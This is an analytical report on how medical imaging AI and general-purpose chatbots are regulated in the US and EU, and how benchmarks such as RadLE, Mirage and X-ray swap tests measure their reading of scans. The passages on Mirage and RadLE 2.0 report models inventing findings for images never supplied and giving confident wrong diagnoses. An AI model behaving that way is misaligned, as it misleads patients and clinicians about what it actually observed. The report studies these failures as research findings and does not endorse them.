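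This system is defensible because an imaging tool that does one bounded task under a doctor's eye poses less risk than a drug or an implant, and requiring a large trial for every update would delay improvements. Clearance also brings continuing duties. Gleamer must report injuries connected with its software, control changes to its design and keep its labelling truthful. The Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some diagnostic AI devices from review if their maker already had a clearance in a similar category and a robust plan for monitoring products on the market. The FDA refused in April 2026, BioWorld reports. The refusal seems right, because performance can vary so much between products and hospitals that a company's earlier success is weak evidence of how well its next algorithm will work.

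A clearance does not cover other things the same foundation model might do. DeepHealth says the model under Chest XRay will speed up the development of further findings. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer, Sham Sokka, as saying that the model will also support "additional intelligent interactive experiences over time". The September clearance covers only four categories of finding.

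### The same X-ray in a chatbot

Suppose a man with a cough uploads his chest X-ray to ChatGPT and asks what is wrong with him. The reply may mention the same shadow that ChestView would have marked with a box, and it may also suggest a diagnosis, which ChestView is not designed to do. Yet OpenAI has not needed clearance to offer ChatGPT, because it presents the product as a general assistant. OpenAI's developer guide warns against using its model to interpret specialised medical images.

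Such warnings support a company's position but do not settle it. Under its rule on intended use, the FDA can consider everything a company does and says, so a disclaimer in the terms of use would be a poor defence for a company whose advertisements showed patients getting diagnoses from their scans. Disclaimers in a chatbot's answers, which have become rarer, are only part of that evidence. It is less clear how much a company's knowledge counts. Under the rule, the maker of an authorised device is not held to intend a new use solely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way. The rule has no comparable sentence about a general chatbot whose maker knows that patients upload X-rays.

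People sometimes assume that chatbots escape regulation through an exemption for software that merely offers advice. Congress did create such an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, for what the FDA calls clinical decision support. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar system.
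- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Chest XRay fails the first condition, so it remains a device even though only doctors use it and they make the final decision. A chatbot marketed for reading patients' X-rays would fail the first and the third. But if a doctor typed in the radiologist's written findings and asked for possible diagnoses, the software would be handling text, and a product sold for that purpose could qualify for the exemption. The same general-purpose model could therefore be exempt in one product but not in another.

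The other exemption people invoke, for general wellness, covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, such as a program that suggests when to go to bed. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some other low-risk wellness products. An app that looks for lung nodules fits neither category.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support software and wellness products, mostly in the direction of less regulation. It had previously held that decision support should offer doctors a range of options. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It also loosened its policy on wearable monitors, including for some estimates of blood pressure, as long as makers do not market the product for diagnosing disease.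 Neither document extended the exemption to software that analyses medical images, and the FDA could not have done so by guidance because the statute excludes such software.

Device law does not allow unregulated X-ray readers, but it usually does not cover a chatbot because the maker does not offer the chatbot for reading X-rays. As a result, a chatbot that interprets X-rays very well and one that reports tumours that aren't there have the same legal status, as long as neither company promises to find disease. The lack of a clearance therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose model reads scans badly, and even if the model is on a billion phones, regulators may never have checked how well it reads them.

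Defenders of the current rule argue that a definition based on what software can do would be unworkable, because people also ask search engines medical questions and a company can't run a reader study for every use its customers invent. That is a good reason not to regulate a general-purpose model as though it were ChestView, but it is less persuasive when the model is reading a scan. A search engine returns pages written about disease in general, whereas a chatbot interprets one person's image. The company could also have the model decline such images, as ChestView declines X-rays outside its scope. Because the law relies on stated intention, it leaves this important choice to the maker.

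### Counting devices that contain language models

Public claims about medical AI often rely on the number of FDA authorisations. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the FDA's list that counted 1,430 devices authorised between September 1995 and December 2025. Of these, 1,094 (76.5%) were in radiology and 1,376 went through 510(k). Innolitics counted 81 more authorisations in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second, of which 59 were in radiology, bringing the total to about 1,600 by mid-2026.

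The FDA compiles the list from product codes and from terms in the devices' public summaries, and describes it as incomplete, according to MedTech Dive. The list includes products as different as sleep monitors and burn-wound scanners, and does not identify which ones contain a language model. In July 2025 the FDA said it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, including large language models and systems that combine several kinds of data. In May 2026 Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* still described this tagging as planned.

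Without tags, Innolitics had to search for such devices by hand. It found only two 510(k) summaries that used the words "foundation model", both for Aidoc tools that flag urgent findings on CT scans. The summaries for four more devices described a related architecture or training method. Innolitics inferred another eight from press releases, research papers or the breadth of the product's functions, for a total of 14. The evidence for those eight is weak. They include Paige Prostate, a cancer-detection tool for pathologists, which Innolitics itself says is older than its maker's foundation model and has a different design.

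Innolitics suggests that companies use familiar phrases such as "deep learning" to make a new product look more like its predicate and to reveal less to competitors. If so, the FDA's list understates how much the technology inside imaging devices has changed. However, the products on the list of 14 are specialised for tasks such as finding fractures, reading heart rhythms and detecting high blood pressure, and none is a general-purpose chatbot.

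A single "foundation model" tag would not stop readers from confusing the two technologies, and could make the confusion worse. Chest XRay's foundation model was trained on chest X-rays and draws boxes, while a language model is trained mostly on text and writes sentences. If both had the same tag, a reader of the list might conclude that the FDA had cleared something like ChatGPT to read X-rays. A tag that recorded the model's input, its output and who uses that output would be much more informative.

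### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to evaluate devices whose output is open-ended. The paper does not change policy or set requirements. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had held advisory meetings on generative AI since 2024 but had not previously set out a comprehensive approach. Comments closed on 19 October.

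The paper starts by defining generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to create new content, including text and images, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). By this definition, a device that writes an X-ray report is generative and one that only draws boxes around nodules is not, even if both are built on foundation models. Aidoc's First Read, a generative tool that drafts reports, received a Breakthrough Device Designation in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), though that status is not permission to sell it.

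The FDA proposes to sort software functions by two kinds of risk: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting alone. Software that tells a radiologist about a possible nodule would rank lower than software that tells a patient with a collapsed lung to stay at home. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) adds that functions for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

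The paper proposes a testing process modeled on how doctors qualify, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A company would first test its device on reusable benchmarks, then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for instance by running the software on real patients' data without letting anyone act on its output, or by having clinicians judge its answers. The company would test the final device for its intended use, so a high score for the underlying general-purpose model would not be enough.

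The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which could suit software that changes often. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper also raises considerations specific to foundation models. These models could make monitoring harder, because a company that builds a report-writer on someone else's language model may find that its product behaves differently after the supplier updates the model. Similarly, an upgrade to mammography machines tripled the callback rate of a British AI system that had not changed.

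Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, gave the paper a mixed review. She considers most of the proposed tests reasonable but points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, so the new names could confuse more than they clarify. Gleamer's studies of ChestView support her point, since its test of the software alone and its reader study correspond roughly to benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Her more serious criticism is that companies have to decide what a device should do before anyone can set a pass mark, and the paper gives no guidance on doing this for software whose answers vary. She also doubts the proposal to accept less certainty early in exchange for monitoring later. The FDA has endorsed that idea for new and high-risk devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on it, and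 the new monitoring duties may require powers it lacks.

Current politics favour faster authorisation. In its press release, the FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster, while the director of its device centre, Michelle Tarver, promised an approach that also protects patients. If the agency accepts less evidence before sale, patients will learn even less from the phrase "FDA-cleared" unless companies also publish their monitoring results.

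None of this would bring an ordinary chatbot under device law, because the paper covers only products that are already medical devices. A company could submit a specific version of a general-purpose model for the FDA to evaluate on a specific imaging task. Until one does, neither the clearances of imaging tools nor the rules for generative devices provide a regulator's assessment of the answer given to the man who uploaded his X-ray.

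### The European rules

The European Union also first considers the maker's intended purpose, but it adds a second set of rules for AI. DeepHealth sells a version of Chest XRay there that uses the same underlying model and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News. This version carries a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

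Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The maker must evaluate the clinical evidence, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. No EU agency reviews each device as the FDA does. Whether the regulation applies depends on the manufacturer's "intended purpose", as stated in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose is usually not covered, as in the United States.

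The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that must be independently assessed under device law. This includes most diagnostic imaging software. Makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, document their training data and its possible biases, keep records, and design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. They do not yet apply, so European imaging tools are still regulated mainly under device law.

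The duties for general-purpose models came into force earlier, in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties concern matters such as large-scale accidents and misuse, and none of them requires a developer to measure how often its model misses a tumour.

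| | Chest X-ray software | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Applies, with independent assessment | Usually does not apply |
| AI Act duties | High-risk duties, from August 2027 or later | General-purpose model duties, since August 2025 |
| Required test of accuracy on X-rays | Yes, for its stated purpose | No |

A company can truthfully say that its chatbot complies with the EU AI Act and that the Act has strict rules for medical AI, even though those strict rules do not cover the chatbot. If another business builds the chatbot's model into a product for diagnosing X-rays, that business must meet the medical device rules and, once they apply, the Act's high-risk duties. It cannot use the model developer's compliance as a substitute for its own clinical evidence.

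## General-purpose models tested on scans

No regulator requires OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to measure how well their chatbots read scans, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who build their own tests. Nearly all these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. Benchmarks cost far less than a trial, and a team can rerun one soon after a new model comes out. But they differ so much in what they measure that the same model can score poorly on one and close to expert level on another.

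### Fifty hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately difficult benchmark of the same name from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed scans, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each had to have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The team has kept the images private so that they don't end up in companies' training data.

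Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models tried to diagnose every case from one image, with no medical history. The researchers used the models' public websites in August 2025 and ran each model three times. They gave every model the same prompt, to act as a radiologist and return only the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

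| Reader | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. On a scan of a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder, GPT-5 missed the swelling and described cysts in two normal kidneys, so it diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. On one chest X-ray, it listed signs of over-inflated lungs but concluded that the image was normal. In another case, it found two abnormal fusions between bones in a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

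GPT-5 scored almost the same on its lowest reasoning setting (25%) as on its highest (26%), although the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66. If the model misreads the image at the start, longer reasoning mostly elaborates on the mistake.

### Progress within three months

The September results were soon out of date. On 20 November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model had scored 51% on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. That score came from a single run on the web, while three runs through the programming interface (API) averaged 57%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed an acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for an intussusception of the small bowel, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. In its reasoning, Gemini located the appendix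 and ruled out several similar conditions before giving its diagnosis.

Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than GPT-5, but the claim that it overtook the trainees is less certain. The trainees' overall score in the September paper is 45%, but their scores by scan type are 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by number of cases. By that figure, Gemini 3 Pro scored below the trainees on the web and roughly matched them through the API. GPT-5's scores by scan type do average to its overall 30%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between models.

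Even if 45% is correct, the gap between Gemini's web score and the trainees' is three points out of 50, and it compares one run with four people. The speed of the change is a much better argument for general-purpose models. Over the same three months, Google improved a general model and its score on hard scans rose by more than 20 percentage points, though nobody had trained a new radiology product for these cases.

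### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

RadLE 2.0, which the lab released in 2026, has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models and radiologists had to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 4, and could also answer "I don't know".

The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 10. "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two models each get ten cases. Model A answers all ten with full confidence and gets six right, so it scores 60 − 40 = 20. Model B answers six with full confidence, gets five right, and answers "I don't know" to the other four, so it scores 50 − 10 = 40. Model A has the higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but model B gets twice the points because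 it made one confident mistake instead of four.

If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average return from answering with full confidence is:

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above one half. A model that can accurately estimate its own reliability should therefore abstain, or state less confidence, when $p$ is below one half.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Those totals look low partly because of the penalties. A reader who always answered with full confidence would score 988.7 by being right about 75% of the time, and 758 by being right about 69% of the time.

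The gap was smaller on raw accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists. It had been available since November 2025, and newer models in the test, including Claude Fable 5, did not beat its accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored best on a third measure, which gives credit for passing uncertain cases to a human. Which of these models is best at radiology therefore depends on whether the priority is the most correct diagnoses, the fewest confident mistakes or the most sensible referrals.

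Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

The scoring rule penalizes a confident error exactly as much as it rewards a confident correct answer, a choice that readers can dispute. For a possible cancer, a false reassurance might deserve a heavier penalty than a false alarm, and a rule that reflected this could rank the models differently. Even so, the current rule accounts for how confident a model is when it is right or wrong, which accuracy leaves out and a patient with a chatbot's answer badly needs to know.

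### Repeated tests

A hospital also needs software to give the same answer about the same scan on different days. In the first RadLE, Datta and colleagues measured agreement between each model's three runs using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64 and Grok-4 averaged 0.41. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about zero, but that number means little because the model got almost nothing right.

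*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared two generations of OpenAI and Google models on 106 questions about images of the brain and nervous system. The newer models were more accurate, but not consistently more reliable across repeat runs. Each repeat used the same model, image and wording, so a patient who asked twice could get two different diagnoses.

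Asking a second model to check the first may not help. In the brain-scan study by Milan Toma and colleagues, one of five chatbots mistook a stroke for a bleed on the wrong side. The researchers then asked each chatbot to grade the others' explanations. According to MedBound Times, one marked down all the others because it had mistaken the recent stroke for a long-standing abnormality. The study used a single image, so it shows that a confident checker can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

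More recent evidence from outside medicine suggests that images are still a weak point. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper from November, tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The tasks did not involve medical scans, so these percentages don't apply to them, but Datta and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5 a year earlier.

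### Why multiple-choice scores run higher

In the neuroradiology study, expert radiologists got 91.5% of the questions right. GPT-5 scored 23.6 percentage points lower, at about 68%, and Gemini 2.5 scored 21.7 points lower, at about 70%. On RadLE, GPT-5 scored 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%.

RadLE's cases are harder by design, and the question format also matters a lot. The neuroradiology questions were multiple choice and came from Radiopaedia, a free teaching site whose pages may well be in the models' training data. RadLE offered no answer options, and its cases had no detectable copies in public datasets.

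Scores are higher still where most of the questions are text. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 exams that Spanish graduates take to enter specialist training. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. On questions with an image, the odds of a correct answer were only about a third of the odds on other questions. When the researchers withheld the images, the odds dropped to about a ninth. The models therefore got useful information from the images but remained much weaker on these questions than on text. The overall 94.8% hides this difference, and readers could easily take it as proof that AI can do a doctor's work, including reading scans.

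An earlier South Korean study found the opposite about images. Researchers at Yonsei University tested language models on picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases* reports that the models were equally accurate with or without the image, and that their accuracy depended heavily on how much text came with it. The text in such a quiz may describe a patient's age, symptoms and blood tests, which can be enough to reach the diagnosis.

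### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University published *Mirage*, in which they wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models with no picture attached. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, instead of saying that the image was missing. When the prompt included a common instruction to base the answer on visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

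Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. The model invents the whole scan, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds a false detail to something real. GPT-5 wrote a formal report of a normal chest X-ray that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area on the left side of a non-existent brain MRI and diagnosed a stroke.

Many of the invented findings were serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. Many replies were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent attention.

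The prompts in that experiment falsely stated that there was one attachment, which partly excuses the model's mistake. But this could happen in practice, because software that passes scans to a model may automatically add such a line even when the upload has failed. Asadi and colleagues also found that the chat websites detected a missing image more often than the API did, until they added the same line about an attachment. A missing scan is therefore less dangerous when a patient forgets to attach it than when a hospital's automated system loses it without anyone noticing.

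### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then tested four leading models on questions from six established benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models' scores without images were 70% to 80% of their scores with them. At that rate, a model that got 80 questions right with the images would still get around 60 right without them.

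That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes correct guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a model that scored 70% with the images would have a ratio of 71% even if it only guessed without them. The paper's raw counts for another benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, show large differences between models. Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49% correctly without images and 66% with them, a ratio of 75%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% correctly without images and 78% with them, a ratio of 49%. The newer model gained much more from the images, which fits its large improvement on RadLE.

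ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a very small text-only language model with about 3 billion weights, on 100,000 of the public practice questions with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading model that could use the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that read like descriptions of an X-ray.

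It could do this because the questions contain clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues point to statistical patterns that people can't easily spot, some of which may come from the language models that now help to write benchmark questions. Suppose, for example, the correct option tends to copy a radiologist's wording while software writes the other three. A model trained on 100,000 such questions could learn to recognise the radiologist's style and pick the right answer about a collapsed lung without any information about the lung. Qwen2.5 is unlikely to have memorised the answers in its original training, because it was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

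The result is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the models. Qwen had been trained on questions from the same source as the test, an advantage the radiologists did not have. The experiment does not show that GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro used the same cues. But if a company advertised its model as "better than radiologists" on ReXVQA, the same claim would be true of a program that cannot process images.

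This objection applies much less to RadLE. Its prompt was identical for all 50 cases, so it gave no clue about which disease a particular patient had. To score 51%, Gemini 3 Pro must have used information from the images.

### Cleaning a benchmark

To find questions that can be answered without the image, researchers have long removed it, told the model so, and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many such questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model becomes more cautious when told the image is missing, and stops using patterns it would otherwise use.

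Their remedy, B-Clean, works on any existing benchmark:

1. Run every model under comparison on all the questions without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the practice questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it can also answer.
4. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

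Asadi and colleagues applied steps 1, 2 and 4 to three benchmarks, which cover microscopy, medicine and general academic subjects respectively. Accuracy before and after cleaning was as follows.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
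| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

These drops are large, especially on microscopy, where the models ended up near the 20% expected by chance, but part of the effect comes from the method itself. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, so B-Clean would delete about half of a good set of questions. The questions that remain are also those on which the obvious guess is wrong, although knowing which diseases are common is a legitimate part of a doctor's skill. Asadi and colleagues accept some of these problems. They advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part, and they stress that their results do not show that models never use images.

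They also recommend benchmarks that are private or change regularly, and a routine report of how far a score falls when the image is removed. This last measure takes little work and is easy to understand. If a company announced that its model had scored 78% with medical images and 38% without them, readers would learn more about the model's vision from the second score than from the first alone.

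### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A model that reports when an image is missing might still answer without using the image when it is there. In June 2026, a German group (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by changing the X-ray while keeping the question the same. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on a large collection of hospital chest X-rays and their reports.

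For example, a model might correctly answer yes when asked whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The researchers then replace the X-ray with one from a patient who has no such fluid, and a model that uses the image should now answer no. As a control, they also try an X-ray from a third patient, who does have fluid. The answer should still be yes, but a model might change it just because the picture is different.

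The study tested eight open-weight systems. It did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Two systems received only the question. Another, RAD-DINO, had no language model. It used an image network with a simple classifier for each finding, and was the closest thing in the study to a task-specific imaging model. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct answers that changed after each swap.

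| System | Accuracy | Changed when the finding changed | Changed when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (images only) | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
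| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |

A perfect reader would score 100% in the third column and zero in the fourth. Four systems clearly used the image, but when the finding changed, they kept around half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. LLaVA-Med-7B received the X-rays but answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, which suggests that it was responding to the image without interpreting it. RAD-DINO's accuracy is not strictly comparable with the others' because it could answer only 1,852 of the questions.

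Accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. A text-only model outscored two systems that received the images. In one block of 452 questions, every X-ray showed the finding in question, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The text-only model scored 91.8% on that block, 4.5 points higher than Gemma.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a constant answer always gets 50%. On questions that could only be answered from the image, Gemma reached 63.4%, about 10 points more than the text-only model. RAD-DINO reached 66.0% on the portion of those questions it could answer. In a reader study with three radiologists, the two who read a balanced set of 200 cases got 86% and 82% right, while the systems got between 50% and 73%.

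The image-only classifier, RAD-DINO, did best, but it usually gave the same answer when the diseased area was hidden. The researchers blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding and counted how many correct answers changed. The share was 6.3% for RAD-DINO and 17.5% to 33.5% for the three language models that used images. RAD-DINO may have been using signs elsewhere in the image, some medically reasonable and some not. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier research in which imaging classifiers had picked up on scanner artefacts. Task-specific software therefore needs this kind of test as well.

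### What separates these tests from a clinical trial

Benchmarks can show that a model fails on a certain kind of image, has improved since its last version, or has been prematurely described as performing at expert level, but a high score can't show that using the model would benefit patients, and RadLE does not claim otherwise.

RadLE consists of hard cases, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can show about routine practice. General-purpose models might do considerably better on ordinary broken wrists. But the test also makes the job easier, because a CT examination can contain hundreds of images and RadLE supplied one. Somebody had already found the slice that shows the disease, and finding it is a large part of a radiologist's work.

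Every case in the first RadLE also had a diagnosis to find, so the benchmark could not measure specificity. The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, could count false alarms because it included nearly everyone who came for screening. The swap study did include X-rays without the finding, but in proportions its designers chose. As with mammograms, the share of alarms that are correct depends on those proportions. A system with a sensitivity and specificity of 65%, about what the image-using systems achieved, would be right in 65% of its alarms if half of the patients had the finding, but in only 9% if 5 in 100 had it.

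Benchmarks also usually test the model without a doctor, and the two together can do better or worse than either alone. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which five readers received a language model's suggestions. For a patient with mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, three of the five had the wrong diagnosis until the model suggested the right one, and then all five were correct. In another case the model was wrong and four of the five accepted its answer. The model's stated confidence strongly affected whether readers accepted its suggestions, which makes the confident errors in RadLE 2.0 more worrying than a count of mistakes would suggest.

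Accurate AI does not automatically improve a radiology department's work, either. In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Eric Topol of Scripps Research notes that several recent studies of generative AI did not find the expected benefit from pairing it with physicians. His co-author Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard says this is partly because radiologists do not know "when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, similarly warn that badly presented results can add to a radiologist's mental workload and offset the benefit. MASAI's results reflect these effects as well as the software's performance, because its radiologists made real decisions with the scores on their screens.

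Finally, benchmarks do not track what happens to patients. A model may correctly name a rare tumour that the radiologist would also have named, or one whose diagnosis would not have changed the treatment. Finding out whether a model saves lives requires comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without it.

A general-purpose model would be obsolete long before a trial as long as MASAI, which enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main outcome in 2026, could report its results. Datta and colleagues point out that even the current version on a website can change without notice. Benchmarks may therefore be the only evidence that can be gathered in time, which is a good reason to run many of them. But their scores are not evidence about patients, and a hospital that adopts a model because of them is accepting an unmeasured risk.

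A hospital could measure some of that risk without a five-year trial. It could keep the model's version and prompt unchanged and run it for a few months on every chest X-ray that arrives, with nobody acting on the output. Comparing the model's answers with the patients' eventual diagnoses would give a false-alarm rate on complete examinations, at the true prevalence of disease. If the hospital kept the scans, repeating the test for each new version would take only computing time. The test would not show how doctors respond to the answers, but a trial could then study that with a model that had already performed well enough to justify one.

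## Models trained on scans that also write and converse

Several systems published in 2026 are hard to classify as either imaging software or general-purpose models. Their developers trained them on hundreds of thousands of hospital scans and on the reports that radiologists wrote about those scans. Some can answer questions in ordinary sentences or draft a whole report. A critic could fairly argue that if one program both reads scans and writes text, there is little point in separating evidence about "imaging AI" from evidence about "language models". RADAR and Neuro-VL, both from autumn 2026, best support that objection.

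### One model for 146 abdominal findings

Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, developed RADAR with the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University and other institutions, and published it in *Science* on 18 September 2026. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title calls RADAR the first expert-level general medical imaging AI, says it is meant to replace the models companies have usually built, each for a single disease. DAMO says that each of these models takes about two years to build, because experts must label the scans by hand, and is no use for any other disease.

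RADAR learned from reports that radiologists had already written. According to *RADAR*, the developers' own summary, the training set held more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced abdominal CT examinations and 15 million image-text pairs, or about 37 per examination, because the developers divided each scan by organ. A small tumour occupies very little of a CT examination. Zhang Jianpeng, an algorithm specialist at DAMO, says in 钛媒体's *全球首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上Science，阿里宣布开源* that the usual way of matching images with text works badly on such sparse material. RADAR's software therefore separates the liver, pancreas, stomach and other organs, and matches each with the part of the report that describes it.

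DAMO's team tested RADAR on nearly 40,000 examinations from routine care, covering 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures, and its average AUC was 0.913. In a separate study, RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions each read the CT scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better than all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. When the radiologists worked with RADAR's prompts, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7% per case.

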